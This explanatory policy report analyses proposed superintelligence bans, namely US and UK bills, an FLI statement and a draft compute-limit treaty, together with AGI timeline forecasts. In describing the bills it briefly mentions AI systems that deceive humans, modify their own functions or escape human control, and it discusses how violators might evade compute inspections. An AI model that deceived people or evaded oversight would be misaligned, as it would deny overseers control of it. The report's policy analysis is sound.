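# Would banning superintelligence halt all AI development, and how near is AGI expected to be?

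## The two questions and the terms they turn on

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would be much better than the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does roughly the full range of human cognitive work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition and has been signed by more than 70,000 people. In 2026 proposals to prohibit superintelligence reached the US Congress and the UK Parliament. Critics say such a ban would stop all AI development. This report asks whether they are right and how soon AGI and superintelligence might arrive.

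The two questions belong together because the reach of a ban depends on how far superintelligence is from the systems companies already build. If it is fifty years away and needs methods nobody has thought of yet, a government could forbid it and leave today's laboratories mostly alone. If it is two or three training runs away, using the same chips and much the same methods as current products, a ban would have to stop some of the work now under way. Uncertainty about the distance also matters. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a model treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Their draft forbids steps toward superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself because they are uncertain when further progress would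 produce it.

### AGI and superintelligence

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Most published definitions are roughly similar, but they differ widely on which humans the system must match and on which tasks.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ..." *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes this definition in attacking the whole concept. The definition's standard is paid work, and "most" allows for many jobs that the machine cannot do.

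In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) judge AI by cognitive abilities instead of jobs. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their score gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. A system that scores 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues say the score does not directly predict automation.

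*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and practiced forecasters, uses a third definition that is much harder to meet. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

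Two people could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently. For example, a system might do most paid work better than people do but forget everything when a session ends. It could well be AGI under OpenAI's wording. It would not be AGI on the ten-ability test, where it could score 90% at most. Under the survey's definition, the answer would depend on whether there is any desk job it can't do and on how much it costs.

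Experts already disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced its arrival in 2023, based on that year's language models, while other veterans of the field say that even current systems are not AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. There is no generally accepted test for AGI, and the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a test or a definition.

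The terms are confusing partly because people often use "general," which describes a system's breadth, to mean how capable it is. In Musser's examples, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. To separate the two qualities, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a grid, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes. One axis runs from narrow to general. The other rises from "competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) through "expert" (the 90th) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). On this grid, superintelligence is both general and superhuman.

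Definitions of superintelligence are worded more alike. The Future of Life Institute describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks." In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. They prefer this term to AGI, which they find too vague to guide policy. In their example, an AI system might threaten national security but not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes. Neither definition of superintelligence gives an inspector anything to measure. Scher and colleagues, who were drafting a treaty, define ASI by its ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity." Nobody can test for that ability, so their draft also presumes that anyone who breaks its limits on AI development without authorization is trying to build superintelligence.

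Definitions of AGI and superintelligence can also overlap. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems that perform roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously at or beyond expert level, and he lists "superhuman" general-purpose AI as another name for it. A forecast of full AGI in his sense is close to a forecast of what other writers call superintelligence.

Narrow AI is AI for one task or field. Playing chess, ranking search results and forecasting the weather are clear cases. AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of biological molecules, is a less clear one. In ordinary speech it is a specialist tool, but Bengio and colleagues count it as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt such models to many other tasks, like designing new molecules. Anyone drafting a law that exempted "narrow AI" would have to decide whether the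 exemption covered AlphaFold 3.

### How developers make and run a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that together turn an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. The computer tries an example, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this a huge number of times.

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns broad knowledge from a vast amount of text, images or other data. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on selected examples (fine-tuning) or by having it attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts (reinforcement learning).

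Inference means using a finished model. The computer calculates an answer from the model's weights without changing them. Deployment means putting a system into real use, either with customers or inside the company that made it. A deployed system usually includes more than a model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access.

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The total number of them in a training run measures how big the run was. (Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. The total is more like a distance.) For a standard language model the total is easy to estimate, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) sets out:

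training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. The 6 arises because each parameter costs about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out the correction.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, is rated at 989 trillion operations per second, so ten thousand of them working at half that speed would finish in about two weeks. Answering a question skips the correction step and takes only about 2 × N FLOP per token, or 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 1,000-token reply. The company would have to produce about 30 billion such replies before inference had used as much computing as training.

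Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can calculate it before a training run begins, whereas nobody can reliably predict a new model's capabilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that both rules count only the compute used for training, not inference.

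A FLOP count measures how much computing was used to train a model, which is an imperfect guide to the model's ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as methods improve, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching the example run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take only about 2 × 10²³ after three years. Developers can also shift work from training to inference by letting a model reason at length, or try a problem many times, before it answers. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example in which a capability needs 10²⁶ training FLOP if the model answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it samples repeatedly. Reinforcement learning also makes the training count less clear, because the model has to generate practice answers before the program can reward them, so training itself includes inference.

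### What "all AI development" contains

A claim that a ban would halt "all AI development" is hard to check, because the phrase lumps together people who do very different things. It helps to split it into five activities:

1. Using existing models. A programmer asks a chatbot for help, or a hospital has a model summarize its notes. This is inference and nothing else.
2. Building products on existing models. A company connects a finished model to its own records, a search engine or a customer-service page.
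3. Training narrow AI, such as a weather model.
4. Training larger general models, the successors to the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents.
5. Research into better training methods: new network designs, new learning algorithms, better ways to prepare data.

Later sections test each proposal against this list.

These categories overlap slightly. Most people would say that a firm fine-tuning a general model on its own X-ray images is building a product. Under the definitions of Scher and colleagues, it is also carrying out a training run, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which writing prompts does not. How much product-building a text affects therefore depends on how it treats fine-tuning.

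Training larger models and research into methods need separate entries because either can produce progress without the other. The standard example is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, it cut the computing needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A rule that capped the size of training runs but left research free would slow the growth in ability without ending it. Some proposals therefore restrict research too, which is where many scientists are least willing to accept limits.

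### Bans and pauses

A ban is a prohibition with no fixed end date. It may be permanent or last until stated conditions are met. A pause is a temporary stop, for a set time or until rules are in place. In practice, they differ in what happens by default. A six-month pause expires, so anyone who wants it to continue has to win the argument again, while a ban stays in force and the burden falls on those who want to lift it.

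On this usage, the 2025 statement calls for a ban. Its signatories set no end date and want the prohibition kept until there is both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably and strong public support. The same institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a pause, since it asked for a stop of at least six months. Not all writers keep to this distinction. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called the 2025 statement a "moratorium" in its newsletter, and Scher and colleagues use "halt" and "pause" for a stop that they think might have to last decades.

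A ban's duration is also separate from its scope. A six-month pause on all large training runs would interrupt more current work than a permanent ban on a system that nobody is close to building.

### How to read a forecast

A single year given as the date for AGI, such as 2050, usually summarizes a fuller forecast. A full forecast gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by each date. That probability rises over time, but it may stay below 100% if the forecaster thinks AGI might never arrive. The median is the year in which it reaches 50%, meaning the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. For a group, the median is the middle one of the members' answers.

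A single forecast year for AGI can leave out how likely AGI is and how uncertain its timing is, as the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 shows. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the survey's panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

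Allowing for the supposition means multiplying the chances by 80%, which gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance therefore reaches 50% some years after the headline date of 2050. These figures are rough because they combine the middle answers to separate questions. The total rises by 20 percentage points over the 11 years from 2039 to 2050, or slightly less than 2 points a year, so the experts thought AGI very unlikely to arrive in 2050 or any other particular year.

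Likewise, an arrival in 2039 would not prove them wrong, since they gave it about a one in five chance. A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. We judge that by checking, over many forecasts, whether events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time.

Each date also applies only to the event defined in the question. For the institute, that event occurs when a majority of a panel agrees that a product on sale at a tolerable price qualifies. A laboratory could privately run an equally capable system years earlier at ruinous cost, and that would not count as the forecast event.

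## What the proposed bans say they would forbid

The Future of Life Institute's open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (March 2023), whose signatories included Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, called on every AI laboratory to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders later copied these passages into the findings of his bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Of the five activities listed in the previous section, the letter concerned only the training of larger general models, and it stated that the signatories were not asking for a pause on AI development in general. It gave no way to measure how powerful a model is. A law would have needed such a measure, though its absence mattered little while GPT-4 was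 new and no model on sale was clearly stronger.

The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would be lifted only with scientific consensus and public support. It does not specify who would judge the consensus or whether an opinion poll would be enough to show the support. Its definition of superintelligence covers essentially all cognitive tasks, so a model that beat everyone at mathematics and programming but could not learn a new job over several weeks would not qualify.

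Read literally, the statement does not forbid any of the five activities unless one of them produces such a system. The word "development" is a problem because companies cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities, so they could develop a forbidden system and not know it until afterwards. A campaign statement can leave that unresolved, but a criminal law has to specify beforehand which training runs are lawful.

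### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced this bill on September 3, 2026 and released its text on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause "advanced" AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce both measures.

The definition of superintelligence appears to have changed between the two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar issued on September 3, included any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," as well as any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A press release from Sanders's office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described systems that "surpass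 human intelligence," which is a higher bar.

Reports of the bill itself agree that it sets the higher bar, covering systems that exceed human ability rather than match it. Cappelletti (2026), who had the text before its release, reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability." Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, also use "exceeds." Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, describes a system that beats human performance "in most domains or tasks." Four reporters are unlikely to have dropped "match" by accident, so the bill is best judged by "exceeds." Only Stan reports the change from "a broad range" of tasks to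 "most," so that change is less certain. Neither Cappelletti nor Roll Call mentions the clause about easily modified systems.

Both versions also cover AI capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whether or not it outperforms people at any particular task.

The difference between "match or exceed" and "exceeds" matters for models already on sale. Most definitions of AGI require a system to equal human performance, so the September 3 wording would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. Another Senate bill, S. 2604, uses nearly the same phrase to define AGI, which in the Congress.wiki text has the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks."

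"A broad range" of tasks is also fewer than "most." A prosecutor could have argued that GPT-5 already matched people across a broad range of tasks, citing its full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing on the ten-ability test. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement. If OpenAI's president was right to think of Astra as AGI, it met the summary's definition of superintelligence at release.

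"Exceeds" is harder to satisfy, but how much harder depends on which humans the law means. If it means the median adult, current models already write programs and translate between languages better, and a court that counted tasks one by one might find that the model won on most of them. If it means the best person in each field, a model would also have to beat leading novelists, trial lawyers and teachers at their own work, and the models on sale probably fall outside the definition. Senator Sanders seems to intend the stricter comparison. In a post that Axios quotes, he described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human." But a court would start from the words of the statute rather than his post.

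A provision on warning signs could affect today's products more than the definition does. Roll Call reports that Casar drew attention to the bill's ban on systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics." These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Chatbots that can bluff at poker, for example, can deceive humans. If the bill bans every system with that capacity, it bans most general models now on sale, including ones that nobody would call superintelligent.

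The other accounts suggest something milder. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary lists the ability to change one's own functions as a warning sign. Under Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, the new agency would monitor models for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities, which would leave a model on the market in altered form. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The milder reading fits his remarks better, but banning a trait is different enough from monitoring it that the statute would have to specify which it requires.

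### The pause on "advanced" AI

The bill's pause would take effect immediately, even if nobody was close to superintelligence. Stan reports that it applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The example run in the previous section, at 6 × 10²⁴, would fall just below that threshold. Congress has no agreed definition of "advanced". Congress Docket's summary of S. 2938, a 2025 bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley, gives a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

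The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so its length is hard to predict. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly issuing minimal rules.

Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, companies would also have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. This is closer to how governments regulate new medicines than to how they have regulated software.

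The pause applies to development, so it would not by itself take finished models off the market. People could keep using them, and companies could keep connecting them to their own records and websites. Fine-tuning is less clear, because the department might regard a software company that retrains a very large model on hospital notes as developing an "advanced" system. The pause would cover narrow AI, such as a weather or protein model, only if its training exceeded the threshold, which is based on the number of operations regardless of the model's purpose. Researchers could test new methods on small models but not at the scale of the latest commercial ones.

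The penalties would apply to violations of both the ban and the pause, and to attempts to get around them. Sanders and Casar proposed up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which they compared with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti reports that this maximum would apply "in some cases." For companies, they proposed the "corporate death penalty," in which the government would dissolve the company.

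The bill did not yet have a number when Roll Call reported on it on September 23. Several employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies endorsed it, but Cappelletti judged that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It has not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

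ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wrote the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, took the bill to Parliament, but the government refused to back it. The bill has not become law, and bills from backbench MPs seldom do without the government's help.

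ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence. It would exclude a system that could outthink every living mathematician but could not interfere with any of these institutions, and it might include a much less intelligent program that could adapt its behavior and disable military communications.

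Current chatbots probably do not meet this definition. Most of the bill's practical effect comes from its rules on what it calls precursors, which it divides into resources, skills and accelerants.

The British bill itself names only one resource, computing power from chips designed for AI. The Home Secretary could require large suppliers to keep a register of their customers, how much computing power each one gets and, if the supplier knows, what they use it for. Suppliers would also have to report suspicious use. Unlike the Sanders–Casar bill, the British bill sets no limit on the size of a training run.

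The bill names four precursor skills:

- breaking into computer systems;
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts;
- acquiring money or other financial resources;
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or robots that can cause physical harm.

A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it "independently," with no meaningful human control over the main steps.

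Deliberate work to improve one of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence, an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Good intentions would be no defence, nor would the fact that the work was a by-product of other research. The ban could catch a security company that trained an AI agent to break into clients' networks on its own, even if the company used the agent only to find weaknesses for the clients to repair. It could also catch a startup whose agent runs an online shop and earns enough to rent more servers. A London hedge fund that trained a better automated trading program would have a stronger case, because a skill counts as a precursor only if improvement in it reasonably suggests that a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The fund could argue that better trading doesn't suggest this.

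The bill also covers developers who improve these skills without meaning to. Suppose a company in Britain trains a new general model to write better software, and outside experts judge that it is also noticeably better than the old one at breaking into computers. This can happen because a model that understands software better will often be better at finding its weak points. A court would then presume that the company's work had carried a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. The company would be guilty if it had not properly considered the risk, or if it had gone ahead where a reasonable developer would have stopped. If it had also ignored precautions the government required, and that failure was connected with the risk, a court would normally find it reckless.

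Those precautions would largely determine whether anybody in Britain could train a larger general model. The Home Secretary would have to make developers filter their training data and avoid rewarding dangerous skills. Developers would also have to manage abilities that carry over into those skills, and programming is an obvious candidate. Training could continue if "manage" means testing the model and restricting who can use it. But if it means preventing the carry-over altogether, developers might have to stop improving general models, because nobody has a reliable way to make a model much better at programming without also making it better at hacking.

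The draft contains some protection against the stricter reading. The burden on each developer would have to be proportionate to the risk. The Home Secretary would have to give Parliament evidence that the precautions restrict no more than the threat requires, and review that evidence at least every six months.

ControlAI's bill names one accelerant, automated AI research. Pursuing the goal of having AI systems do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy" would be a crime, again with a maximum sentence of life. A system has this autonomy if it shapes the research's aims or methods without a person approving them before each major stage. Researchers could therefore have an AI assistant write code for an experiment they designed, but could not let it choose, run and revise a series of experiments overnight without their approval. Human-led research into better training methods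 would remain legal, as long as it did not deliberately improve a precursor skill or recklessly risk superintelligence.

The draft has no general exemption for narrow AI, universities or safety research, and it also binds the government's laboratories. Most narrow AI would be safe in practice because tasks such as forecasting rain do not involve any of the four precursor skills. Safety researchers would be at more risk because they sometimes train a model to deceive or hack to study how to stop it, which looks much like deliberately improving a precursor skill. An individual's only defense is to show that they lacked intent, could not reasonably have known what they were contributing to, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A researcher who deliberately trained a model to hack could not meet those conditions.

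People using existing models would mostly notice no change. However, if a system reached or approached a dangerous level in one of the four skills, the Home Secretary could use an emergency power to order the company to restrict or stop using it for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no law.

Companies convicted of developing superintelligence would face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to order the forfeiture of the model's weights and the equipment used to build it, and would normally then have to order their destruction. The draft still has mistakes, one of which leaves the offence of ignoring the precautions, in section 13(9), without a penalty. The draft instead sets a fine for breaking section 13(7), which requires the Home Secretary to review the evidence for those precautions.

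The ban would also apply only if a substantial part of the work took place in the United Kingdom. An American company could therefore train a larger model in Texas and sell access to it in London, provided the model was not itself superintelligent. The bill would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide treaty and to hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months.

### The data center moratorium

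The data center bill, which Sanders introduced on March 25, 2026, would restrict buildings and equipment but would not forbid any kind of model. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Nobody could build or upgrade an AI data center until Congress had passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products, sharing the industry's gains with workers and protecting the places where data centers are built. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. The U.S. Senate text defines an AI data center as any site used to develop or run AI "at scale," or any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has either very high-power server racks or liquid cooling. The second definition applies whatever the site's purpose,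 so the bill could stop an upgrade to a large supercomputer that forecasts the weather. The bill would also bar exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centers, but a larger training run would leave less computing for their customers. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the commerce committee on the day it was introduced. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, it has not become law and will lapse with the current Congress.

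### Defining superintelligence in law

Lawmakers have tried to define superintelligence by comparing it with people and by describing the damage it could do. None of these proposals specifies which tasks or which people to use in the comparison. Ordinary usage will not help a court much. Roll Call reports, for example, that President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would call all AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

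Hawley's bill, which would set up a program to evaluate advanced AI, adds conditions to the comparison with human cognition. As Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes it, the program would look for systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. A chatbot that only knew more than most people would not meet that description. The added conditions exclude more of today's products but also require inspectors to prove more.

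A definition based on damage is closer to what the sponsors fear, and it avoids arguments about whether writing a good novel counts as a cognitive task. But, as with the definition in the model treaty by Scher and colleagues, nobody can safely test whether a system meets it. Developers would have to rely on experts' predictions, and the experts might disagree.

Vagueness is a serious problem when the penalty is prison, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. Regulators can reduce the uncertainty by basing the rule on things they can observe before a system becomes dangerous, such as the number of operations in a training run or a model's score on a hacking test. But these measures also catch systems that are not superintelligent. A company can use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a mediocre model, and an AI agent can be very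 good at hacking but poor at almost everything else.

The critics' claim therefore depends much more on these supporting rules than on the definition of superintelligence. None of the five proposals would stop all the listed activities. The Sanders–Casar bill would clearly stop the largest training runs, at least for a time, and the British bill might too, though it doesn't mention their size. In the table, "free" means that a proposal does not directly limit an activity.

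| Proposal | Using existing models | Building products on them | Training narrow AI | Training larger general models | Research into training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Free | Free | Free | Stops for at least six months if the model would be more powerful than GPT-4 | Free, except in training runs that powerful |
| 2025 statement | Free | Free | Free | Free unless the work counts as developing superintelligence | Free unless the work counts as developing superintelligence |
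| Sanders–Casar bill | Free, unless the ban on precursor traits covers the model | Mostly free; fine-tuning a very large model is unclear | Free below 10²⁵ operations | Stops at 10²⁵ operations until rules exist, then requires a charter | Free on smaller models |
| UK bill | Free, except under an emergency order | Mostly free; illegal to build in a stronger precursor skill | Mostly free; same limit on precursor skills | Depends on how strict the precautions are | Free if people direct it; illegal if AI does much of it autonomously |
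| Data center bill | Free, but computing capacity stops growing | Free, with the same shortage | Free, with the same shortage | Free, but only in existing data centers | Free, with the same shortage |

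## What a treaty built on computing limits would stop and leave running

A ban in one country would not stop the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their model treaty is meant to stop everyone at once. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council that acts only by consensus. A technical body under the council would set the detailed limits and coordinate inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to it.

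Although its title mentions only superintelligence, the draft treaty would also prevent AGI that could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues want progress to halt before anyone builds such a system, because they think it might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years.

### Limits on training runs

The draft would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval beforehand and monitoring throughout, while smaller runs would need neither. Models that already existed when the treaty took effect could be trained further, but each run could use at most 10²³ FLOP, which would keep companies from greatly improving the large models they already own.

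To get approval, a developer would have to show the technical body all its training code and data and estimate how much computing the run would use. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be on site and agree in writing before training started. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

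The upper limit is low by current standards. The example run in the first section, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be six times the limit. To comply, its developer could train the model on only about 1.7 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using both, but nobody could train either again. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit.

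The authors deliberately set the limit low. They don't know how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high would be much worse than one that is too low.

### Finding and watching the chips

Enforcing a limit on training runs requires detecting violations, so the draft also regulates chips. It counts them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Any group of chips exceeding 16 H100-equivalents, whether in one place or networked to work together, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

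The number 16 comes from how long a cheat would need. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 16-bit numbers behind the H100's rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second. This doubles the speed. They also assume that the chips spend half their capacity on useful work, which brings the effective speed back to 989 trillion:

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

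10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

Reaching 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, or two years. A hobbyist would therefore be unlikely to pass 10²² by accident, and a cheat with 16 hidden chips would need a lot of patience to pass 10²⁴. Larger clusters are much faster, so the authors' plan is to find those first:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registering clusters of this size |
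|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The treaty text gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit, but the authors' more detailed plan allows two years for clusters with fewer than 100 chips. Someone with 99 hidden chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about four months, well before that deadline. The authors can tolerate this because they don't expect a model of that size to be dangerous, at least with 2025 training methods.

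Big sites are easy to find. One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city, and its power lines are visible in satellite images. A cluster of 16 chips draws only as much as 16 homes, so governments would depend on sales records, informants and police stings to find it. By one estimate, smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

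Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models, so inspectors would need to tell inference from training. One method is to slow the connections between chips, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, which takes much faster links than answering users' questions. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to check that it gives the same result. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Controls built into the chips might eventually do some of this, but the authors expect good ones to take two to five years to develop.

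Reinforcement learning would be harder to recognize because so much of it is inference. A violator might generate the practice answers at a declared site and update the model's weights somewhere else.

Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips. If anyone tried to build superintelligence, members could use sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centers. The treaty would have no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

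### Why the draft also restricts research

A fixed limit on FLOP gets weaker as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 15 months. After three years, a training run at the limit would produce a model that takes 27 times as much computing to train today.

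The technical body could lower the limit to compensate. To hold ability constant, it would have to cut the limit to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year, 10²³ after two and 4 × 10²² after three. The limit would reach 10²², where monitoring starts in the current draft, after a little over four years. The chip rule would also stop working. After three years, one H100 could do in about 14 months what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, and the treaty lets anyone keep a single H100 without declaring it. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

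They also worry that a sudden advance like the transformer could undermine the limits with little warning, whereas steady progress would at least give the technical body time to react. Their other worry is that some approach other than today's neural networks might succeed with far less computing, which would make counting chips pointless.

The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities or greatly reduce the computing it needs;
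- ways of training a model across scattered sites or evading the FLOP limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- faster or more efficient designs for AI chips.

The technical body would divide this research into controlled work, which could continue if officials could review it, and prohibited work, which no one could carry out, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modeling and medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. A drug researcher who accidentally found a better way to train general models would have to report it through a secure channel.

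The commentary is broader than the article it explains. The article covers improvements that would "significantly" increase a model's abilities. According to the commentary, the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or cheaper to train, including better methods of inference. A technique that made training 2% cheaper would probably be legal under the article but not under the commentary, and so would a software company's better method for making a finished model check its own answers. Researchers would need to know which standard applied before they started work.

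Enforcement would focus on researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to building the most capable models. Governments could plausibly track a group that small. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a few of them working on an unusual method with ordinary computers would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and accept it here only because they think the treaty would fail without it.

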